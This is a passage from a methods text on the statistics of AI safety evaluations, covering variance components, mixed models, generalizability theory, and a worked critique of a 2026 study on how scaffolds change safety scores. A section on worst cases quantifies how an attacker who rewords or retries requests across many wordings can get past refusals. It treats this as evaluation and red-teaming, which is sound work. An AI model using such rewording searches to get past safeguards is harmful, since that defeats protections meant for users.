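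$$V = \frac{s_i}{n_i} + \frac{s_w}{n_w} + \frac{s_{iw}}{n_i n_w} + \frac{s_r}{n_i n_w n_r}.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{V}$. For the running example, let the components be $s_i = 0.04$, $s_w = 0.0016$, $s_{iw} = 0.02$ and $s_r = 0.06$. These numbers are invented, but they fit the reported rate of 0.86. Their sum, 0.1216, is close to the variance of single yes-or-no scores with that mean, which is $0.86 \times 0.14 = 0.1204$. The wording component is the smallest and corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between wordings.

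| Design (one run each) | What the claim leaves random | $V$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, 1 wording | Runs only | 0.00015 | 1.2 points |
| 400 requests, 1 wording | Requests and runs | 0.00030 | 1.7 points |
| 400 requests, 1 wording | Requests, wordings and runs | 0.00190 | 4.4 points |
| 4,000 requests, 1 wording | Requests, wordings and runs | 0.00163 | 4.0 points |
| 400 requests, 16 wordings | Requests, wordings and runs | 0.00021 | 1.5 points |

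The first three rows describe the same 400 answers. If requests and wording are both fixed, only chance in the runs can change the result. If the requests are random but the wording is still fixed, $s_i$ and $s_{iw}$ also contribute to the standard error, which is then 1.7 points, as the usual formula gives. The usual formula is therefore correct for a claim about one wording. For a claim about wordings in general, the same data have a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% margin of about 8.5 points.

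Ten times as many requests hardly help, because the term $s_w/n_w$ stays at 0.0016 and the standard error can never fall below 4 points. Sixteen wordings reduce it to 1.5 points. That design takes 6,400 calls to the model, but the team can get most of the benefit without any extra calls. If it assigns each of its 400 requests at random to one of the 16 wordings, 25 requests to each, the variance is

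$$\frac{0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06}{400} + \frac{0.0016}{16} = 0.0004,$$

and the standard error is 2.0 points. With 40 wordings and ten requests for each, it is 1.8 points. That is slightly wider than the 1.7 points for a single wording, but it belongs to a much broader claim.

If the claim covers only a published list of 40 wordings, the wording term shrinks further. A team that draws 16 of the 40 can multiply $s_w/16$ by $1 - 16/40$. If it uses all 40 equally often, the term is zero.

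### Estimating the components

A team that has tested only one wording cannot calculate the 4.4 points, because no statistical method can estimate $s_w$ from a single wording. $b_w$ adds the same amount to every answer, so the data look the same whether the true average is 86% and the wording is typical or the true average is 80% and the wording adds 6 points.

With several wordings on the same requests, the team can calculate the variance between the wording averages and subtract the part due to noise. In the example with 16 wordings, it should find a variance of about 0.0018, of which $(s_{iw} + s_r)/400 = 0.0002$ is noise. But the estimate is very rough with only a few wordings. If the wording effects follow a normal distribution and we ignore the noise, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four wordings, and from 0.74 to 1.5 times with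 16. When most of the uncertainty comes from a few wordings, margins of error also need a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96, about 3.2 for four wordings and 2.1 for 16.

Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) points out that a study with one run per combination cannot separate the run-to-run noise from the most specific interaction, here $s_{iw}$. The team needs to separate them to decide whether more runs are worth paying for, but not while it uses one run, because the two components then have the same divisor. Anand used three runs per combination and nearly got a false estimate of the noise. The service through which he called the models had stored earlier responses, so 99.8% of the repeats were at first byte-identical, which made the noise look like zero.

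Messing uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two model responses is better, to show the effect of leaving components out. He had language models judge 4,676 of these contests and then simulated studies with one judge and one wording. The usual 95% intervals did reasonably well at 100 contests, but at 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. More data made the intervals narrower, but they were still centred on the result of one configuration.

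A small pilot can show where to spend the budget. In AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether responses cross safety lines, Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and the interaction between judge and item for another 16.7%. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

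Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% in that analysis. This does not contradict the running example, because Messing varied the wording of the judge's instructions, using responses that the tested models had already given. The figure therefore does not measure how the instruction to the tested model affects its refusals. In RefusalBench, a change in that instruction moved some models' refusal rates by dozens of points. Messing's pilot was also small, with 141 responses to only 36 requests.

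### Fixed items or a population of items

The difference between 1.2 and 1.7 points in the table comes from whether the claim covers these 400 requests or all requests like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops a statistical model for both kinds of claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces this work, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions.

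Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can be almost the same while their margins of error differ. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without a significant difference in generalized accuracy. Extra runs also reduce the standard error more when the items are fixed. If the refusal team sent each request ten times under its one wording, the standard error would fall from 1.2 to 0.4 points for the fixed requests but only from 1.7 to 1.3 for the population. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give 0.5 points, which is too large for the fixed requests and too small for the population.

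A developer can treat the items as fixed when checking whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same requests. A claim about what users will encounter nearly always has to generalise to the wider population of requests, because users send requests that aren't in the benchmark.

Many published intervals answer the narrower question but are not labelled as doing so. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals clearly separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

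One level of a population can contribute much more variation than another. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four small language models on question answering in several languages. For one of them, aya-expanse-8B, scores had a standard deviation of 12 points between languages. Within a language, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points from resampling the questions and about 0.8 from regenerating the answers. The average over languages is thus quite precise for the languages tested but much less so for languages in general. A safety team that tests refusals in seven languages must likewise choose whether its hypothesis is about those seven or about languages in general.

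NIST also shows why two tests with the same score may need different designs. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, models were fairly consistent across runs of the same question, but their scores varied more from question to question. They were less consistent across runs on the arguments. In the notation above, $s_i$ matters more for the tables and $s_r$ for the arguments, so extra runs would help more with the arguments.

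### Mixed-effects models

The formula for $V$ assumes that every combination has the same number of answers. In real studies, some answers are missing, and there are often design factors too. A mixed-effects model handles both. It estimates an average for each level of a design factor (a fixed effect) and a variance for each random factor (a random effect). The model omits factors that the team held constant.

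In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, the refusal team could write

`refused ~ place + (1|request) + (1|wording) + (1|request:wording)`

where `place` is the position of the instruction, which the team reports separately. Each term in brackets asks for one variance component, and the package treats what remains as run-to-run noise.

For yes-or-no scores, statisticians usually prefer a generalized linear mixed model, which works with the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate. Keller and colleagues use one. According to NIST, it often gives more precise estimates than simple averaging but requires more assumptions. Its components are on the log-odds scale, so a team can't put them into the formula for $V$. The team should also convert back to rates before averaging. If a model refuses 98% of requests under one wording and 62% under another, the average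 rate is 80%, but averaging the log odds and then converting gives 90%.

A mixed model accounts only for the variation that its terms represent. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies such models to safety benchmarks, with repeated answers to the same prompts under different combinations of modality and search. Every model includes a random effect for the prompt, so repeated answers do not count as new prompts. But a single effect per prompt assumes that search shifts the log odds equally for every prompt. If search makes answers to some prompts safer and answers to others more dangerous, the margin of error for its average effect will probably be too narrow, and the model needs another random effect that lets the effect of search vary between prompts.

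Researchers brought these methods to machine learning from other sciences and first used them to study training. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) trained three image-recognition programs a total of 9,000 times, varying the random seeds and training settings. The settings produced a standard deviation of 4.2 points in accuracy, while the seeds produced one of 0.6 points.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, objected to removing every source of randomness to make a result exactly repeatable, because the conclusions then hold only for one training configuration on one test set. They proposed letting the settings vary and measuring their effect with mixed models. As an example, they retrained a news summarisation program whose developers had reported the best of ten runs. The best retrained version still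 beat the best version of an older program, but by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Their paper is now mainly of historical interest for tests of hosted models, because outsiders cannot retrain those models. Evaluators vary wordings, judges and harnesses instead, but the same statistics apply.

### Generalizability theory

The general framework behind the formula for $V$ is generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It was first used in education, where examiners wanted to know how much a pupil's mark depended on the task and the rater. In this theory, the thing being compared is the object of measurement, and the conditions of measurement, such as tasks and raters, are facets. A generalizability study estimates the variance components. A decision study then uses them to predict the precision of other designs, as in the table above for 4,000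 requests and for 16 wordings.

The generalizability coefficient expresses how reliably a study tells its objects apart:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance between the objects' averages over the whole population of conditions, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance that can change their relative positions. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and many researchers treat 0.8 as good enough. It is useful when a team compares ten models, but it has no meaning for the refusal study, which has only one model, so the team needs the standard error there.

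In such a comparison, a wording that lowers every model's refusal rate equally doesn't affect the ranking, so $s_w$ drops out of $\sigma_\delta^2$. The interaction of model and wording remains, because some wordings suit some models. But $s_w$ drops out only if all models get the same wordings. Li and Ni checked this by comparing models with themselves on two different halves of their prompt grid. Pooling all the settings produced a false winner 18.7% of the time.

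*Knowledge without Wisdom* also defines an absolute coefficient, which counts all the components as error. Safety claims often need the absolute version or a plain standard error. If a new wording lowers every model's refusal rate by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but a claim that the best model refuses at least 80% of requests may no longer be true.

Anand applied the theory to benchmarks on which language models act as judges. He collected 350,000 judgments by nine judges. With a single judge, the interaction of system and judge stays in the error however many items the team adds, and the coefficient approaches a ceiling of

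$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ that of the interaction. For questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, the ceiling was 0.60. The panel deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one, however. With the six current judges alone, the ceiling was 0.798, and a study would need five judges to reach 0.8 instead of 25. The coefficient therefore depends on which judges count as the population.

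The ceiling also depends on the scoring method. It rose to 0.986 when the judges chose the better of two responses instead of giving marks, so a single judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so a team using this method has to present each pair in both orders.

The choice of object, a complete system or its underlying model, matters just as much. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents. For complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, with the scaffold as a random factor, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised them by at most 0.097. Nine of these benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the exact size of the scaffold component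 is uncertain. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for general rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, for the same reason that testing 16 wordings is more reliable than testing one.

Hagmann and colleagues used another object of measurement, the test sentence. Their coefficient is the share of variance that comes from differences between test sentences, so a high value means that some sentences are consistently harder than others, not that the test can distinguish two systems. Readers therefore can't interpret a reliability figure without knowing its object of measurement and its population of conditions.

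### How firm is a ranking?

Rankings can look more certain than the data behind them. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own non-safety evaluation of eight open model variants. The models had to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and Sarkar measured how much the lists from repeated runs overlapped. Average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across the models.

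The ranking was tested with a bootstrap, which imitates new studies by drawing from the existing data with replacement. Each of the 10,000 repetitions drew a set of prompts, scored all eight models on it, and ranked them again. The last model kept its place in 99% of the usable draws and the second-to-last in 86%. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. The evaluation could identify the worst model but not the best, partly because the model in first place had usable results for only three prompts, while the runner-up had 22.

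Keeping the same rank is a strict test, since a model that swaps places with its neighbour fails it. The bootstrap also can't add levels that the study didn't sample. If a study uses one wording, every resample contains only that wording, so the bootstrap misses $s_w$, as the usual formula does.

Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt in more than one batch of runs, so his analysis needed a rule for which results to keep. One rule kept the batch with the larger time budget, and another kept the earliest batch. Repeated runs agreed perfectly in 35 of 127 combinations under the first rule and in 26 under the second. Switching rules required no new answers, but it moved the headline figure by 7.1 percentage points and changed the ranks of three models.

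Both rules are defensible, and no standard error accounts for the difference between them. Sarkar's first comparison, which found a difference of only four points, was misleading because he had replaced one row of the table instead of applying the second rule throughout. A team that has not settled such a rule in its frozen protocol should run the whole analysis both ways.

### An average or a worst case

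An average over wordings is the right measure when the wordings arise in ordinary use and the total harm is roughly the sum of the harms from individual failures. A regulator can use it to estimate how many harmful requests will get through across all developers' products. It is the wrong measure when someone who wants the harm can choose the wording, or when one failure would be so serious that good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for it. A claim that a model is safe "however it is instructed" also needs more than an average, because a single wording that makes the model behave unsafely disproves it.

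The worst case can mean two things. If $p_{iw}$ is the chance that the model refuses request $i$ under wording $w$, a team can look for the wording with the lowest average refusal rate,

$$\min_w \mathbb{E}_i[p_{iw}],$$

or it can let the wording differ for each request,

$$\mathbb{E}_i[\min_w p_{iw}].$$

The first suits a developer who has to choose one instruction and might choose a bad one. The second is closer to the case of an attacker who rewords each request until something works, and it is never higher than the first.

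The average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker who rewords or retries requests would succeed. Suppose a model refuses 86% of requests on average and an attacker tries each request in 16 wordings. If the model always answers the same 14% of requests and refuses the rest, the attacker succeeds on 14% of them. If every attempt has an independent 14% chance of success, the attacker succeeds on $1 - 0.86^{16}$, or about 91%. The variance components help locate a model between these extremes. A large $s_i$ means that the failures are concentrated in certain requests, while a large $s_{iw}$ or $s_r$ means that rewording or retrying is likely to help the attacker.

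Worst cases are harder to estimate than averages because the lowest rate in a sample keeps falling as the sample grows. Messing gives a formula for the opposite case, in which a developer tests $K$ versions and publishes only the best score. The expected gain is $\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)]\,\sigma$, where the $Z$s are independent standard normal draws and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. By symmetry, the formula also gives how far below the average we should expect the worst wording to fall. With the running example's average of 86% and standard deviation of 4 points, the expected lowest true rate is about 82% among four wordings, 79% among 16 and 76% among 100. A report of the worst wording found is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of wordings tried.

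A percentile doesn't have this problem. In the example, the model refuses less than about 79% of requests under the worst 5% of wordings, and testing more wordings makes this estimate more precise without pushing it down. A percentile is a good target if the claim is that nearly every developer's product will be safe. The extremes are still uncertain when the sample is small. If all of 16 randomly drawn wordings meet a safety threshold, up to 17% of the population of wordings could still fail it, at 95% confidence. A team would need 59 wordings without a failure to bring that figure down to 5%.

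If an attacker may choose the wording, searching for wordings that make the model fail is usually more efficient than drawing them at random. The protocol should then fix the search procedure and its budget, and the result shows only that the model can fail at least this badly. The worst wording found may have scored low partly by chance, so the team should test it again on new requests before reporting the rate.

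## A worked case: does a scaffold change measured safety?

Most of these choices come up in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which examines whether models that do well on safety benchmarks still do well when a program splits up their task or makes them review their own answers. Gringras has revised the paper since it appeared in March 2026, and several of its headline figures have changed.

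### The design

Gringras ran each model in four configurations.

| Configuration | What happens to a question |
|---|---|
| Direct access | The model gets the benchmark's instructions and the question, and answers in one call |
| ReAct | The model writes down a thought, may use a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. The tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt |
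| Multi-agent critic | The model answers. A second copy with different instructions checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls ("workers") each answer one of these, and a final call (the "reducer") combines their answers |

The ReAct program calls the model again only after the model uses a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded runs. In the other runs, ReAct was a single call with a longer prompt, so it's less of a test of agents than the name suggests.

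The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and the European model Mistral Large 2. They answered questions from four sources:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people in a short passage. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the right choice is then "unknown".
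- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tempts the model with common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy set (500 questions) asks for an opinion after the user has revealed their own. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests together) mix 375 harmless requests that the model should answer with 125 that it should refuse.

With one answer per combination, this makes $6 \times 4 \times 2{,}617 = 62{,}808$ evaluations. Gringras later excluded 2,696 of them, leaving 60,112. The largest excluded batch was 2,000 sycophancy answers labelled Gemini 3 Pro that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different evaluation object. These answers stayed in the published results for months.

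He registered the hypotheses, the scoring and the main comparisons before collecting data, but added Mistral and the sycophancy set afterwards. The items he had registered as a sycophancy test turned out to be factual questions about AI, and he kept them as a control. A program extracts the chosen letter from answers to the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash judges the XSTest and OR-Bench answers blind, after a cleaning step removes signs of the model and the scaffold from each answer.

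### Testing for no difference

An ordinary significance test assumes that the scaffold has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the study may be too small to detect an effect. Suppose a team tests 100 questions with the scaffold and 100 others without it, and finds a 76% safety rate in both groups. The 90% interval for the difference would still extend about 10 percentage points either side of zero.

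An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. If $\delta$ is the true difference between the scaffold and direct access, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference that the team would call negligible, the data have to contradict two hypotheses:

$$\delta \le -\Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \ge +\Delta.$$

Testing each one-sided hypothesis at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% interval for $\delta$ lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

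Over all questions, ReAct and the critic each lowered the safety rate by 0.8 points. Their 90% intervals run from −1.19 to −0.30 and from −1.37 to −0.28, so both pass. Both intervals also exclude zero, so these scaffolds probably do lower the pooled safety rate, but by less than 2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

The results for individual benchmarks are less reassuring. The table shows the change in percentage points, with a dagger where the scaffold passes the equivalence test.

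| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21† | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28† | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63† | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48† | +6.68 |
| All questions | −0.8† | −0.8† | −7.3 |

Only four of the 12 separate comparisons pass. The critic passes overall because its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel out, and it would have failed with more BBQ questions. The BBQ loss comes from passages that contain the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions may be the cause. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistently the instructions asked the model to look for bias. Neutral instructions moved BBQ scores by less than 4 points. The most insistent ones lowered every model's score, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and models more often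 chose "unknown" when the passage gave the answer.

Averaging over models hides as much variation as averaging over benchmarks. Map-reduce barely changed the overall sycophancy score, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Across all benchmarks, the effect of map-reduce ranged from −15.5 points for Opus 4.6 to +0.9 for Llama 4.

The published intervals come from resampling the questions while keeping the same six models, so they describe only those models. If we treat the models as a random sample and calculate intervals from their six effects, the 95% interval for map-reduce runs from about −14.6 to +0.6. The 90% intervals become −2.4 to +0.9 for ReAct and −3.2 to +1.6 for the critic, and neither scaffold passes the equivalence test. This calculation is rough because there are only six models and they were hand-picked. But it suggests that the study can't establish equivalence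 for language models in general.

### The missing answer options

Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA. In a post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he describes finding the reason for the map-reduce loss by accident, when he traced what the model received at each step. He recorded 1,285 calls from 450 runs. Half of the 150 prompts that asked the model to split up a question contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. The workers answered open-ended sub-questions, and the reducer then had to match their answers to a list of options the workers had not been given.

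To measure how much this mattered, he ran a version of map-reduce that gives every worker the options. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way.

| Model | Safe answers of 200: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
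| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, providing the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. The shares for individual models are much less certain. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. Gringras at first attributed the rest of the loss to "genuine reasoning disruption", but he no longer divides the loss this way. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, so it changed the prompt in two ways, and the unrecovered loss could have several causes.

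A small comparison also supports this. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI agents, has a map-reduce program whose workers also see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, LangChain's program lowered accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's lowered it by 28.

He then tested the answer format directly. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, once by direct access and once through a program that sent the full question to three workers and combined their answers.

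| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (70) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (30) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (60) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (10) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a knowledge exam (50) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format therefore moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on the same questions. The low end of that range is BBQ, for which the original version of the paper reported a larger difference of 16.2 points. The format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple-choice form, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in open-ended form.

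These differences mix the effect of answer format with the effect of scoring method, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could have produced some of the gains. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* disputes this, arguing that a lenient judge would also have raised scores on the two control sets. But each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so the judge could have been lenient on one and strict on another. The set of facts about AI is also a weak control because it has only ten questions, and the interval around its difference of −1.0 runs from −16 to +15.

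The format experiment can't explain the map-reduce loss by itself, either, because open-ended questions raised the scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while map-reduce lowered them. The experiment does show that using several calls isn't harmful in itself. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 by direct access and the same number through three workers given the full question. The run that restored the missing options is still the best evidence that they matter, but it doesn't quite justify the post's conclusion that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", since 40% of the loss remained and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

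### The role of each factor

Readers could easily take the study to show that map-reduce scaffolds make language models less safe, while ReAct and critic scaffolds don't. The table compares each factor's role in the design with the role that broad conclusion would require.

| Factor | What the study used | Role in the design | Role in the broad conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Four named ones | Design factor | Design factor |
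| Program and internal prompts of each scaffold | One version of each | Held constant | Random, but not sampled |
| Model | Six named ones | Design factor | Random, but not sampled |
| Benchmark | Four named ones | Design factor | Random, but not sampled |
| Questions | Up to 2,617 | Random | Random |
| Answer format | Multiple-choice on three benchmarks | Meant to be constant, but changed with the configuration | Random, but not sampled |
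| Scoring | Letter extraction, or one judge | Held constant | Held constant |
| Runs | One per combination | Random, with a single draw | Random |
| Output limit | 1,024 tokens | Held constant | Not mentioned |

The second row matters most. Gringras acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of a scaffold's structure from that of its internal prompts, because he wrote only one version of each scaffold. A claim about map-reduce in general therefore rests on one program, much as the first refusal team's claim rested on one wording. To check that the result didn't depend on his choice of analysis, he ran 18 analyses with different benchmarks, models and treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce did significantly worse in all of them, but they all used answers from the same program.

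The answer format was an unlisted factor, like the layout of the solved examples in Li and Ni's prompts. It changed along with the configuration, so its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold.

The registered plan allowed scaffolded calls 2,048 output tokens, but a configuration error kept them at 1,024. The lower limit could have cut off some of the longer answers that scaffolds tend to produce, although few answers on the multiple-choice benchmarks were unreadable.

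Scoring was constant in the final analysis, but earlier scoring errors had distorted the results. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals, and this method created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings. In a side test of agent toolkits, the program that extracted the answers sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an option. The gap between two toolkits was 48 points with this error and 15 after Gringras fixed it. He noticed the error only because he read the raw answers.

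He also built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Excluding Opus's scores reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. But this check can't show whether the software favors some of the remaining five models. Someone would have to rebuild the software with a different model to find out.

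### Is any overall safety score reliable?

Gringras also asked whether a single score, averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds, could rank models reliably. He calculated a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 (the score can't tell models apart) to 1. On his project page, he reports a coefficient of 0.000 and concludes that composite safety indices are unreliable. The post makes the stronger claim that "no composite safety index achieves non-zero measurement reliability".

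The data never showed that reliability was zero. The estimate was 0.000, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.752, so reliability could have been anywhere from nil to fairly good. Reading the estimate as proof of zero reliability is the same mistake as reading a non-significant difference as proof of no difference, which the post itself warns against. To show that a composite is too unreliable to use, the whole interval has to lie below some acceptable level. The original interval was narrowly below the customary level of 0.8.

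The revised one doesn't. After excluding the mislabelled Gemini answers, Gringras got a coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Other reasonable choices give 0.58 (without the sycophancy set) or 0.37 (with a method that can keep Gemini in despite its missing answers). He now makes a more limited and much better argument, that the data can't settle the question and that nobody should base a deployment decision on a composite whose reliability is so uncertain.

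Adding more questions would hardly narrow the interval, because it comes from resampling models, and the main analysis has only five (Gemini is missing one benchmark). Each resample draws five models with replacement, so it contains only 3.4 different models on average. The models' true averages have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the error in a model's average is about 4.5 points, mostly because different models do well on different benchmarks.

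Whether those differences count as error depends on the claim. The coefficient treats the four benchmarks as a sample of all the safety benchmarks that someone might have used, although Gringras chose them to cover different properties. If the claim is only about the average over these four, the benchmarks are fixed, and the composite can distinguish some of the models. Under direct access, Opus 4.6 scores 85.2% and Llama 4 scores 67.0%, with a standard error of only about 1.2 points on the difference. The composite is reliable for that narrow claim, but it weights each safety property by the number of questions in its benchmark, and it's not obvious why anyone would want that weighting.

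### What the study can declare

The results support a fairly specific declaration.

| Part | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The change in the share of answers scored as safe, compared with direct access, averaged over the questions of the four benchmarks |
| Object: models | The six named models as their providers served them in early 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro on three benchmarks only |
| Object: scaffolds | Gringras's own ReAct, critic and map-reduce programs with their published prompts. The map-reduce workers don't see the answer options |
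| Instrument | Letter extraction for three benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Flash as judge for the fourth |
| Conditions | One run; temperature 0 except for GPT-5.2, which doesn't allow it; at most 1,024 tokens per call |
| Result | Map-reduce: −7.3 points. ReAct and the critic: within 2 points either way |
| Reported separately | Each model and each benchmark, because the effects differ in size and sometimes in direction |

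Gringras also expresses the map-reduce result as one extra failure for every 14 questions ($1/0.073$). Under this declaration, the figure applies only to the benchmark questions. A company that sends its customers' questions through a map-reduce program can't expect the same rate, because few customers ask multiple-choice questions.

The broader claim would be that map-reduce scaffolds lower the safety of language models and that ReAct and critic scaffolds leave it unchanged. To support it, a study would need more models, critics with different instructions, and map-reduce programs by several developers, including some that pass the whole question to the workers. It would also have to ask the questions in open-ended form, as most users do. The LangChain comparison is small, but it suggests that the average loss over such map-reduce programs could be well below 7.3 points.

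## Judging a second study: replication, extension or different object

The LangChain comparison is a small second study, and an assessor has to know which claim is being tested before comparing its result with Gringras's. LangChain's smaller loss is no evidence against a claim about Gringras's program, because LangChain's program is a different object. It does count against a claim that map-reduce programs in general have a large effect, since LangChain's program is another member of that population.

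### Four questions in order

An assessor who has the first team's declaration and protocol can ask four questions about a second study.

1. Is the object the same? The assessor compares the model's dated name, the safeguards and the harness with the declaration. If one of them differs, the second team tested a different object.
2. Did the second team keep the other fixed factors, such as the judge and the scoring rule, at their stated levels? If it changed one, it ran an extension.
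3. Did it draw new levels of the random factors from the stated populations? If it reused all the old levels, it only reran the study. If it drew from another population, it ran an extension.
4. Do the results agree, by a criterion that somebody set before the second study?

The question about results comes last because agreement can mislead as easily as disagreement. Suppose a second team tests a newer model that refuses more often, but the team's judge counts fewer answers as refusals, and the result is again 86%. The match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm anything about version 3. The first three questions concern only the two protocols, so the teams can answer them before the second study starts, before anyone knows which answers would be convenient.

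A second team may also redraw some random factors and reuse others. If it sends the original 400 requests with new wordings, it tests whether the result holds for other wordings but learns nothing about other requests.

### Machery's account and its critics

The second and third questions follow the theory in Machery's *What Is a Replication?*, the Resampling Account. On this account, a replication only assesses how reliable the original experiment was. Alongi and colleagues explain that an experiment is reliable in this sense if the same finding would recur most of the time when researchers redraw the random factors and hold everything else constant. An extension tests how far the finding holds under other conditions and whether the original experiment supported its conclusion.

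In a 1995 experiment on reasoning, for example, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage recruited 60 people and used 15 probability problems, each written in four formats. People did much better when a problem gave frequencies instead of percentages. A second study with new people and new problems in the same formats would be a replication, because both the people and the problems stand for larger populations. A study of a fifth format would be an extension.

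Machery wanted to end a long argument in psychology about whether direct or conceptual replications are more valuable. A direct replication repeats the procedure on new participants, while a conceptual one tests the same idea with a different procedure. Machery considers the notion of conceptual replication confused because it mixes replication with extension. Matarese (2022), in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, replies that the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is meaningful and that Machery offers only a misleading "semantic shift".

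Others defend conceptual replication by pointing to what researchers learn from it. In one experiment, people who had been told that some rats were naturally better at mazes recorded faster times for those rats, although the animals did not differ. Suppose that experimenters who wrongly believe their subjects have had caffeine also record faster heartbeats. Machery would call the caffeine study an extension, because almost everything about the experiment has changed. Yet the two studies together suggest that experimenters' expectations distort measurements in general, and defenders say we could hardly conclude this unless one study replicates the other.

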